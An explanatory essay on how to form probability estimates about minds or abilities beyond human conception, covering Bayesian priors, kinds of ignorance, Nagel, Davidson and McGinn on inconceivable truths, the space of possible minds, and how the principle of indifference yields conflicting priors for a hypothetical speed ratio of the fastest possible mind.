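# Estimating what lies beyond human conception: priors, base rates and best guesses without evidence

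## The question and the terms it needs

Estimating what lies beyond human conception is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. The question is what someone should believe about a mind or an ability that nobody has observed or imagined. It comes up in the search for life on other planets, in speculation about what evolution or engineering could still produce, and in any decision whose outcome may depend on something that no one involved has thought of. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, poses the question in close to its simplest form, and begins from the suspicion that human minds are far more limited than people suppose.

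By definition, we have no observations of what lies beyond human conception, and imagination is a poor substitute. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) notes that people pictured gods who looked and dressed like them, used the same technologies and knew no more about the physical universe than they did. It tentatively suggests that this is because human minds form in human surroundings and may be unable to get far outside them. If so, the ways people picture unknown minds are mostly evidence about the people themselves.

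Whether a capability of the kind in question exists, or could exist, is a separate question from how much it would achieve. Wolpert, for example, argues that the range of cognitive abilities across all the species on Earth has grown over evolutionary time, mass extinctions aside, and that if the trend continues, some future organisms will have kinds of ability that no living species has. Even if this is right, the new abilities might let an organism do a year's work in an afternoon, or only let it detect a new smell. Conversely, anyone can work out how much a mind a thousand times faster than a human's would get done in a week without taking a view on whether such a mind is possible.

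### A running example

To state the size question in numbers, let R be how many times faster the most capable possible mind would finish a given task than the best human would. If the best human needs four years for a doctoral thesis and the most capable possible mind needs one, R is 4.

R is a ratio of times because times are easy to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of the ways in which one mind can outdo another, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. For a mind of better quality, it is not obvious what multiplying its intelligence by ten would mean. R avoids this difficulty because it measures only how long the task takes, whatever produced the saving. But a task that no human could ever finish has no R, since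 there is no human time to divide by, and such tasks may well be the ones that matter most.

Suppose, for example, that R lies between 1 and 1,000,000. The lower bound follows from the definition, at least if "most capable" means quickest at the task, because the best human is one of the possible minds and the quickest possible mind cannot be slower. The upper bound is a stipulation with a loose precedent. Nick Bostrom wrote in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But the speed of a component does not limit the speed of a mind, and Bostrom added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than raw speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) illustrates the range with an emulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times biological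 speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Someone who knows only these bounds still knows what R measures, that it is not a billion, and that its average cannot exceed a million. Without an upper bound, they could not be sure that the average is finite. Most questions about unobserved minds come without bounds, so R is an unusually easy case, and any problems it raises are unlikely to be milder elsewhere.

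The existence question is whether R is greater than 1, and the size question is how much greater. Someone can consistently be nearly certain that R is greater than 1 and nearly certain that it is less than 2.

### Credence, prior and updating

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most Bayesians accept.

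One is that credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which holds, must be non-negative and add up to 1. The usual defence is an argument about betting. Take someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. By their own lights, $75 is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. They buy both, spend $105, and collect $100 whatever happens. (The argument assumes that people are willing to bet as they believe, and someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may not be.)

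The other norm concerns how credences should change with evidence. A prior is the set of credences that someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. When the evidence comes in, their credence in every possibility it rules out should drop to zero, and their remaining credences should grow by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A biologist has a credence of 0.2 that a newly found deep-sea fish has a sense unknown in any other animal. She blocks all its known senses and watches whether it avoids an obstacle. She thinks it has a 0.9 probability of doing so if it has the new sense, and a 0.3 probability of doing so by luck if it doesn't. The fish avoids the obstacle.

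| Possibility | Prior | After ruling out | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the sense, avoids | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Has the sense, collides | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Lacks the sense, avoids | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Lacks the sense, collides | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence in the new sense has gone from 0.2 to about 0.43. Bayes' rule reaches the same result in one line. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

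P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

A second biologist who starts with a prior of 0.02 and watches the same fish ends at about 0.06. Neither biologist has made a mistake, and they agree on how strong the evidence is. They disagree only because they started with different priors. This is the problem of the priors, and it can affect even the direction in which evidence moves a credence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some priors that satisfy both norms will raise the researcher's credence that the next raven is black, and others will lower it. A great deal of evidence often brings different starting points together, but without any evidence the estimate is simply the prior.

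Credences about a quantity like R are spread over many values, so a single best guess has to summarize them. Suppose five people guess R, and their guesses are 2, 2, 6, 40 and 950. The mean is the sum divided by the number of guesses, which is 1,000 divided by 5, or 200. The median is the middle guess when they are put in order, which is 6. The mode is the most common guess, which is 2. If the last person had guessed 950,000 instead, the mean would have risen to 190,010, but the median and mode would not have changed. For one person's credences, the mean weights each value by its credence, the median has half the credence on either side of it, and the mode is the value with the most credence. Which of these is the best guess depends on what the guess is for.

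### Three states of ignorance

People say "I don't know" in at least three quite different situations, and a roulette table happens to have room for all of them.

A gambler at a European roulette wheel does not know where the ball will land, but she knows what quantity she is missing and could list every value it might take, from 0 to 36. We are in the same position with R once its bounds are fixed, except that we know the chances for the wheel but not for R.

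Suppose next that she knows there are also American wheels, which have an extra pocket marked 00, and cannot see which kind this one is. She is now unsure which of two listed possibilities is true, so she can divide her credence between them and work out the odds on each number. A similar doubt about minds would be whether the quickest possible thinker would owe its lead to faster parts, many workers in parallel or better methods.

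But perhaps she has never heard of American wheels. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) is concerned with cases like this, in which a possibility is missing from the list. She gives each of 37 numbers a credence of 1/37, the credences add up to 1, and she has broken neither norm. If the wheel is American, she has still overlooked a pocket that comes up once in every 38 spins on average, and checking her credences against one another would not reveal it.

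Faulkner and colleagues also separate possibilities that someone never imagined from those that someone imagined and dismissed. Black swans belong with the dismissed ones. Europeans had the idea of a black swan from at least the time of the Roman poet Juvenal, and used it as a byword for the impossible until a Dutch party found the birds in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century. The difference matters for updating. A possibility dismissed altogether has a credence of zero, and because rescaling only multiplies credences, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. A possibility that nobody imagined has no credence to multiply.

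In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) distinguish uncertainty about what is the case from uncertainty about what could be the case. Much of the standard vocabulary covers only the first kind. Economists speak of "risk" when they can put a probability on each outcome and of "uncertainty" when the probabilities are vague or unknown. Smithson points out in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes* that both words presuppose a complete list of outcomes. His example is a pandemic in which officials set policy as if the known variants of the virus were the only ones, while another may already be spreading.

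It also matters whether analysts suspect the gap, because only those who do can leave some room for it. *Don't know, can't know* (2011) sorts the uncertainties of risk analysis into five levels. Three are inside a model (which event will occur, what the parameters are, and which model is right). The other two are outside it, and cover the inadequacies that analysts acknowledge and those they don't know about.

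Some gaps in awareness close with time. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some thought importing coal was a workable alternative. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it became widely known only in the 1970s, so it played no part in the decision, though it now looks like one of the best reasons for choosing water over coal. Steele and Stefánsson call this condition limited awareness (economists and logicians usually say "unawareness"), and they allow that humanity may never fill some gaps of this kind. Minds beyond human conception belong mostly among the missing possibilities. R has no missing possibilities, because its list of values is complete by stipulation, and this limits how far any lesson from R applies to such minds.

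### No evidence and weak evidence

The phrase "there is no evidence" is ambiguous. In *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that science journalists use it both for claims that are probably true but that nobody has checked and for claims that researchers have firmly refuted. One of his examples is that Henry VIII had a spleen, which is obviously true even though probably nobody ever examined him for one and no journal has published on the matter.

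Bayes' rule allows a stricter usage, in which something is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The fish's success was evidence in this sense, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. We have no evidence when everything we know is equally probable either way, and credence then stays at the prior, however many results we have. Weak evidence does change credence, and it can accumulate. Had the fish's chances of success been 0.35 with the sense and 0.30 without it, the first biologist would have moved only from 0.2 to 0.23, but ten independent results of that strength would have taken her to 0.54.

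Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* describes a newspaper report that there was "no evidence" a new strain of the coronavirus was less lethal, because one study had failed to find a difference. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus probability that the strain was less lethal fell from 72 to 63 per cent, then rose to 80. The forecasters treated the study as modest evidence and weighed it against everything else they knew.

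A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. Bradley and Drechsler compare someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and concluded that it is fair with someone about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Both might give heads a probability of one half, but a run of ten heads should barely change the first person's estimate and should change the second's a good deal. Bradley and Drechsler think the second person may reasonably decline to give a figure at all. They grade uncertainty by how much relevant information a person has, from certainty to ignorance, which means having no relevant information.

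Wolpert clearly thinks we are not at that far end when it comes to minds that nobody has conceived. Human working memory holds only about seven items at once, he notes, a limit that simple computers easily exceed, and every other species we can assess lacks the abilities it would need to understand the physical world fully. Neither fact is an observation of a superior mind, but each might be more probable if such minds are possible than if they are not. In that case, someone who accepts these facts should move away from their prior, even if only slightly. A critic can reply that we would expect these facts either way, so the estimate would still rest entirely on the prior. The question about the king's spleen is easy because Henry was human and we have examined a great many humans. It is much less clear what known group an unconceived mind would belong to.

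## What "beyond human conception" can mean

Calling an ability "beyond human conception" can mean that nobody has thought of it yet, that no human could conceive of it with an unaided brain, or that no human could ever conceive of it, even with the help of instruments, notation, computers or colleagues. The first kind is an unconceived possibility, and the third is an inconceivable one. Everything inconceivable is also unconceived, but something unconceived may still be conceivable. Many things that no human could conceive of with an unaided brain are already familiar.

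### Not yet, not unaided, not ever

Something that people cannot conceive of today may become conceivable later. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, gives the example of a person who has never seen snow and may be unable to imagine it falling. Once someone shows them a snowfall and teaches them to think of it as snow, they can conceive of it. The limits of a whole species can also be temporary. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors report that human brains, which evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet physicists now routinely calculate with curved space-time.

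Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, thinks a human brain on its own probably cannot grasp even long division, let alone calculus. People manage both because they do much of the work outside their heads, with aids such as paper and ink. Similarly, nobody can see ultraviolet light, but anyone with the right detector can find out where it is, so whether humans are cut off from it depends on whether the detector counts. Other people are also an aid. As Boudry and colleagues note, probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientists understand it between them. A claim about the limits of unaided brains may therefore be true of many things and still be a poor guide to what humanity will end up knowing.

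It is much harder to give an example of something humans could not conceive of whatever aid they had, since whoever names one has already conceived of it in some respect. At least two kinds of ignorance do not qualify, because they do not result from limits of the human mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that even a perfect mind in our place could not observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe or predict the outcome of a truly random process.

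The meaning of "beyond human conception" also depends on who counts as human. Edward includes people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than our own. If surgeons rebuilt someone's brain and she began to conceive of new things, she would no longer belong to this group, and her success would not show that the rest of us could do the same. So "with any aid" covers a pencil but not a new brain. The line between them is vague, which makes the phrase equally vague.

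The philosopher Thomas Nagel has long thought that some truths may be beyond human conception. The Marginalian (2012) quotes him allowing that the truth may be beyond us because of intrinsic limits on our minds, and not merely because of the stage humanity has reached. His main argument for taking this possibility seriously is in chapter 6 of his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*.

### Nagel's step from them to us

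Nagel's opponent holds that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, if not now then eventually. Against this, Nagel asks the reader to think about people who never pass a mental age of nine. Following Edward's account, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with a permanent mental age of nine can never grasp certain truths, however patiently anyone teaches them.
2. Those truths hold anyway, and other people can grasp them.
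3. There could be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed the minds of people who stay at nine.
4. Such beings might grasp truths that we never could, just as we grasp truths that people who stay at nine never could.
5. So there might be things that no human could ever conceive of.

The word "permanent" is important. In *The View from Nowhere*, a talk about the book, Brierley retells the argument with young children and professors of quantum science. This comparison is slightly weaker because some of the children will outgrow their limits and become professors.

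Few people would dispute the first two premises. The conclusion about us rests on an analogy, which would fail if a mind that passed some threshold between age nine and adulthood could reach everything, given enough time and paper. Boudry and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that other animals are like adding machines, which have rigid limits, and humans are like universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory.

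But this seems to put the threshold in the wrong place. A patient nine-year-old with enough paper can also carry out any program step by step, and still not understand what it is for. If being able to follow rules were enough to conceive of something, Nagel's first premise would be false. The premise looks true, so conceiving must take more than that, and we have no particular reason to think that adults are the first creatures to have everything it takes.

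The argument establishes only that there might be inconceivable truths. That is a reason not to set one's credence in them at zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.01 and 0.99.

Nagel regards the opposing view as a form of idealism, and says it looks "crazily self-important" at first sight. It is less strange than it looks, because someone can hold it and still believe that mountains would survive the death of every thinking being, as Edward notes in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*. They need only add that whatever exists is the sort of thing we could conceive of when we are around. Nagel reports that his opponents think the general words we must use to state his conclusion, such as "exists" and "true", apply to nothing beyond our more specific ideas of what can exist or be true. Edward complains that Nagel never gives their reasons for this, and so has only explained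 why it is natural to disagree with them.

### Davidson on thought nobody could translate

Nagel was arguing mainly against Donald Davidson. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that the idea of people whose whole way of thinking is closed to us makes no sense. He matches ways of thinking with languages, and treats two languages as expressing the same way of thinking if each can be translated into the other. A radically alien way of thinking would then be one expressed in a language whose sentences are largely true but which we could not translate.

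Davidson concludes that we can't understand, independently of translation, what it would be for a sentence to be true but untranslatable. His argument rests on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for any theory of truth. A theory of truth for German, for instance, must yield for every German sentence a statement like: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement is a translation into English. Davidson thinks Tarski's test captures our best intuition about how the concept of truth works, and the test relies on translation throughout.

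Davidson questions whether we could use a chain of translators to identify a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating it. If a Saturnian told us so, we ought to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

Davidson is nearly as critical of the idea that we might understand only part of an alien language. If a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl, he may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can tell which only by assuming that he is right about most of what you can both see. All interpretation must start from such broad agreement, so Davidson thinks we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

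If he is right, the sentence "There are thoughts that no human could ever have" is meaningless, so no one can assign it even a low probability.

The best reply accepts nearly all of this. Edward describes a child who knows how to play chess and asks why a player has just resigned. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child can understand simpler forced mates but will never understand ones like this. Yet the explanation uses only ideas the child already has, such as king, move and check, so nothing in it is untranslatable. In the same way, superior beings might state truths in ordinary English that no human could understand. Davidson could agree, since he ties truth to what a language can express and makes no claim about how much of it any given speaker can understand.

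The philosopher Timothy Williamson attacked Davidson's position more directly in 1987. Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, presents his argument and then defends Davidson against it. Williamson supposes that cats can think some simple thoughts but cannot think about complex numbers, and that creatures could evolve whose thoughts are as closed to us as ours are to cats. He imagines Martians of this sort who speak fluent English and tell us that only their duller expressions have English equivalents. This deals with the Saturnian problem quite well, because we share a language with the Martians and can recognise them as speakers.

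Mantykoski offers two answers. The first is that the Martians could coin English words for their concepts, in which case Martian is translatable but most of us are not clever enough to use the new words. The second is that what the Martians do among themselves differs from language as much as language differs from purring, in which case it is not language and the concept of truth does not apply to it. The first answer may save Davidson's theory of truth, but Mantykoski accepts that humans might never, in practice, grasp many Martian concepts, which is the point at issue here. The second renames the Martians' abilities but does not make them easier to conceive of. Either way, a person can accept Davidson's conclusion and still ask how likely it is that some abilities are beyond all human understanding.

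### Cognitive closure

Nagel argues that there might be truths we cannot reach, and Colin McGinn thinks he has found one. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. Closure depends on the type of mind, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey. The property of being an electron is presumably closed to monkeys, but electrons are no less real for that. McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that humans are closed to it.

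McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, to show how this would feel from the inside. It could never think about atoms, because it could never perceive one, but it might well notice that ice melts and wonder why. It would keep wondering forever and might mistake its own limit for an inherent mystery in the world.

McGinn takes the general picture from Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not, and regards the existence of such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. Fodor's reason is broader. In the words that Boudry and colleagues quote, he thinks there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", because any finite mind has a structure and the structure restricts what it can represent. If so, the most capable possible mind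 has blind spots too, provided it is finite. McGinn's own explanation is economic. Brains are expensive, and as McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, puts it, evolution pays for what animals need to know and not for what it would be nice to know. On that account an unlimited mind is perfectly coherent but unaffordable. (Other philosophers have drawn the opposite moral from evolution. Boudry and colleagues cite Nicholas Rescher's view that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be an intelligible one.)

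Dennett finds the monkey example unconvincing because a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and so isn't even baffled, whereas humans do understand the question about consciousness. He says that McGinn needs a real creature that definitely understands some question and definitely cannot understand the answer. Edward's chess child fits this description, except that it is invented. Dennett also argues that Chomsky and Fodor are badly placed to be pessimists, since they celebrate the human capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which ought to include the sentences that state the solutions. The chess child counts against this argument, because it can understand every sentence of an explanation and still not understand the explanation.

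The objection from Vlerick and Boudry goes deeper. They distinguish having a true theory of something from having an intuitive grasp of that theory, and note that either can occur without the other:

| | We can intuitively grasp the theory | We cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **We can produce the true theory** | Ordinary understanding | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| **We cannot produce it** | We grasp only a false theory | The true theory would baffle us even if someone handed it to us |

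Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists have equations that accurately describe how such particles behave. Boudry and colleagues discuss a purely mathematical case, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Hardly anyone would claim to be able to picture a tesseract, but anyone can check how many corners and edges it has. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

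McGinn's evidence for closure is largely that the problem of consciousness leaves us bewildered. Vlerick and Boudry reply that bewilderment shows at most that we lack an intuitive grasp, not that we will never have the theory. This seems right, and it weakens the case for closure a good deal. It is not an argument that the human mind is open to everything, and Vlerick and Boudry say explicitly that they have not shown this.

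Boudry and colleagues go further and try to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery, they say, must show that no possible combination of aids would help, including aids nobody has invented yet. Nobody could meet that standard, but nobody could show that some combination of aids will always work either. The example of the anthropologists who were wrong about curved space-time does not settle the question. We have that example only because humans eventually understood curved space-time, and there is no corresponding list of things humans never managed to conceive of. Boudry and colleagues plausibly suggest that if there is a limit, we will experience it as a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop, with each advance taking more effort than the last. If they are right, it may be very hard for us to tell whether something is inconceivable or only very difficult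 to conceive of.

### The space of possible minds

One tempting way to get from "there might be" to a probability is to ask what share of all possible minds would be beyond us. The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave this collection its usual name, the space of possible minds. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued against looking for a single line between things with minds and things without, and proposed mapping the different mental abilities and the designs that produce them. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the minds that have evolved on Earth, any that exist elsewhere, any that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that someone might build. It is called a space because minds that are more alike can be thought of as closer together. Human minds would presumably occupy a small part of it.

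Minds may not differ only by degree. Williamson's argument places cats, humans and Martians on a single scale of intelligence. Mantykoski thinks that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality does not, so there is a break between cats and humans. Whether there are further breaks above us is part of what we want to know. If there are, extrapolating from the differences between existing minds will not tell us much about the minds beyond those breaks.

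Yampolskiy (2014) makes the idea more exact by equating minds with software, and argues on that basis that there are infinitely many minds. Someone who thinks a mind needs a particular sort of body will reject this view, but it makes the space of minds easy to reason about. Every program is a finite string of zeros and ones, so one could in principle list all programs in order of length, and the list would include every possible mind.

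Even so, the size of the space doesn't give us probabilities. Those require a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the space gets. As a toy example, suppose that a mind is a string of one to ten binary digits, and that only the ten-digit strings have some remarkable ability. Of the 2,046 possible strings, 1,024 have ten digits. If every string gets equal weight, the chance that a mind has the ability is about 50 per cent. If every length gets equal weight, it is 10 per cent. If each length gets half the weight of the length before, on the assumption that longer strings are harder to come by, it is about 0.1 per cent. The strings themselves don't determine which of these figures is right.

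We cannot give infinitely many possible minds equal credence. If each gets the same positive credence, however small, the total eventually passes 1, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. Going down a list of the minds and tracking what share have the ability doesn't help either, because the share depends on the order of the list. For example, half the whole numbers are odd when listed in their usual order. If we instead list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, every whole number still appears exactly once, but about two thirds of any long stretch are odd. Whether most possible minds are stranger than ours likewise depends on how we count them.

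It also matters whether we count minds or abilities. Sloman distinguishes the space of designs from the space of requirements they might have to meet, and observes that many designs will usually meet the same requirements. If 999 designs have one ability and one has another, the first ability gets 99.9 per cent of the weight when we count designs but 50 per cent when we count abilities.

Using the space to estimate something therefore requires a view about where minds come from. The weights should reflect how evolution builds brains if the question is about life on other planets, and what engineers can afford and are trying to do if it is about what they will build. These are substantive claims about the world, so choosing the weights is as hard as answering the original question.

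Asking only whether some possible mind has a given ability might avoid the need for weights, since a single example is enough. A larger space of minds offers more candidates, but even an infinite collection can lack something, as the even numbers lack a 7. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none of the infinitely many possible programs can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

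### Describing a capability by its effects

The chess child cannot understand how the mate in four works, but knows what checkmate is and that one player could have forced it. The child could sensibly bet on that player if the game went on, and could also record how often players who announce a forced mate go on to deliver one. So the child has a credence about something it can't grasp, and evidence can change that credence in the usual way.

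This works because the child picks out the ability by what it brings about. One can describe a capability by giving a starting situation, a result, and limits on time and resources, without saying what happens in between. "Given a year of measurements from a volcano, names the hour of its next eruption" is a description of this kind. We can see what would count as success without knowing how such a mind would work or whether a human could follow its reasoning. Either some possible mind can do it or none can, so the two possibilities form a partition and a person can divide their credence between them. The speed ratio R from the running example describes minds in the same way.

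The move avoids Davidson's objection because the description is in ordinary English. It also fits Brierley's view, given in discussing Nagel, that we can conceive of something specifically only if it can affect us, directly or through instruments, and can speak of anything else only in blanket phrases like "beyond our ken". A capability that changes something we can observe meets this condition, even if the mind that has it does not.

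But a description by effects is coarse. Most obviously, it leaves out how the thing works. The child who knows that there is a mate in four doesn't know whether there would still be one if a pawn stood one square to the left. Likewise, someone who knows only that a mind can predict eruptions cannot say whether it could predict earthquakes, or what would make it fail. Even the effect itself may be ambiguous, since many designs can meet one requirement. A mind that correctly names the hour of an eruption may have an excellent model of the volcano, or it may have a way of setting the volcano off.

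A clear description of a capability is also no evidence that anything could have it. We can describe the ability to name the largest prime number, but no mind could have that ability, because there is no largest prime.

Describing a mind by its effects also leaves out its experience. McGinn holds that humans cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat, and a full account of how well the bat catches moths would not help. Effects alone may never settle Shanahan's question of how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds.

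When people list possible capabilities by their effects, the most serious omission is effects that humans would not recognise. A monkey watching someone press a light switch can notice that the room gets brighter, and so learn something about what the person can do, without any concept of an electron. If the same person sends a message by radio, the monkey notices nothing. People will likewise list only effects they have words for, and they cannot tell how many others there are.

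## Why no prior is neutral

Someone who can describe a capability but has no evidence about whether any mind could have it must rely on their prior. Ideally, this prior would be agnostic, meaning that it expresses ignorance and favours no possibility over another. Two people who knew equally little would then reach the same estimate, and neither could accuse the other of bias. A die has an obvious candidate for such a prior, but R, the speed ratio from the running example, has at least three, with medians ranging from 2 to 500,000.

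### The principle of indifference

The usual way to set an agnostic prior is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence, 1/n, to each of n possibilities when there is no known reason to prefer one over another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 but was critical of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). Pierre-Simon Laplace had relied on the same idea a century earlier when he defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones.

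The principle works well in games of chance. The probability of drawing any given card from a shuffled pack is 1/52, and the probability of rolling an even number on a die is 3/6. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no idea which, 1/3 seems the right probability for each door.

We know a lot about dice. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that every face has the same chance, 1/6. Someone who knew only that an object had six faces might also give each face a probability of 1/6, but would have no grounds for expecting the faces to come up equally often.

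Bas van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989) describes a case in which the principle of indifference seems to predict the world without evidence. If a needle falls on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart, and every position and angle is equally likely, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. Repeated trials have agreed closely with this figure. In physics, however, the obvious application of the principle can fail. Two particles in two boxes seem to have four equally likely arrangements, one of which has both particles in the left box, so the probability of that arrangement should be 1/4. Photons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements (both left, both right, one in each), which gives 1/3. Electrons in the same state cannot share a box, so for them the probability is 0. Physicists had to learn from experiments which arrangements to count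 for each kind of particle.

### One question, several lists

The principle of indifference gives no answer until someone supplies a partition, a way of dividing everything that could be true into separate possibilities, and different partitions give different answers. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from Keynes in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we don't know which. France gets a probability of 1/3 if we count three possibilities, but 1/2 if we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles.

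Questions about unknown minds are very exposed to this problem. For example, either some possible mind could name the hour of a volcano's next eruption from a year of measurements, or none could. If we treat these as equally likely, our credence that some mind has the ability is 1/2. But we could divide the first possibility into three, according to whether the easiest method would be to model the rock, to spot a pattern without modelling anything, or to set off the eruption. There are then four possibilities, and the credence rises to 3/4. If we instead divide the ways of failing into two, because the measurements might contain too little information or might contain enough but no mind could extract it in time, the credence is 1/3.

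The same thing happens when we combine questions. Suppose we give each of ten unrelated abilities a credence of 1/2 of being possible. The credence that at least one is possible is then 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. If we instead ask directly whether any of the ten is possible, and split our credence evenly between yes and no, we get 50 per cent.

One defence, similar to one Keynes tried, is to apply the principle only to the finest possible list, which would rule out "British Isles" because it divides into Ireland and Great Britain. But it is doubtful that there is a finest list of ways a mind could be, and even where there is one, using it can make learning impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose biologists discover three species, each of which may or may not have a certain unknown sense. There are eight combinations.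 If each gets 1/8, then finding the sense in two of the species leaves the credence for the third at 1/2, where it started. Carnap preferred a method that also treats the possibilities evenly. It gives equal credence to each possible number of species with the sense (0, 1, 2 or 3), then divides each quarter evenly among the combinations that produce that number. The credence for the third species then rises to 2/3 after one discovery and to 3/4 after two.

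### Length, area or volume

With quantities, describing the same quantity differently is enough to change the probabilities, even if the list of possibilities stays the same. Van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

- Edges run from 0 to 2 cm, and half of that range is favourable, so the answer is 1/2.
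- Faces run from 0 to 4 square centimetres, and a 1 cm edge means a face of 1, so the answer is 1/4.
- Volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a 1 cm edge means a volume of 1, so the answer is 1/8.

These are the same cubes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle of indifference tells us to give similar possibilities equal credence, and that the tricky part is explaining what counts as similar.

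The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published puzzles of this kind in the nineteenth century. In the most famous, the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if we spread credence evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it over the positions of the endpoints, and 1/4 if we spread it over the positions of the midpoint.

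Most commentators have replied that such questions are badly posed until someone says what "at random" means. Van Fraassen thinks this reply gives up the principle of indifference, which was supposed to fill in what the question left out. If we have to be told which quantity to spread our credence over, we no longer need the principle.

### Three even spreads over R

In our example, R is the speed of the fastest possible mind relative to the best human, and it ranges from 1 to 1,000,000. Spreading credence evenly over R puts both the median and the mean at about 500,000.

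But someone might think in orders of magnitude instead, and spread credence evenly over the logarithm of R. In base 10 the logarithm runs from 0 to 6. Its midpoint is 3, so the median of R is 10³, or 1,000. To find the mean, note that even credence over log R gives each value of R a density of 1/(R × ln 1,000,000), where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by R and adding up over the whole range gives 999,999/13.8, or about 72,000. (The mean is far above the median because the largest values pull it up.)

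A third person might ask what share of the human's time the mind would need, which is 1/R and runs from one millionth to 1. If they spread their credence evenly over that range, the median share is about one half, so the median of R is about 2. The mean of R is about 14 (ln 1,000,000).

| Even credence over | Median of R | Mean of R | Credence that R is below 2 | Credence that R is above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
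| R | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| log R | 1,000 | 72,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1/R | 2 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

All three people know the same facts, and none of them is being eccentric. Yet one is almost certain that R is above 1,000, and another is almost certain that it isn't.

For two of the three spreads, the best guess also depends heavily on the upper bound, which we more or less made up. If we raise it from a million to a billion, the median rises to 500 million with even credence over R and to about 32,000 with even credence over log R, but stays at about 2 with even credence over 1/R.

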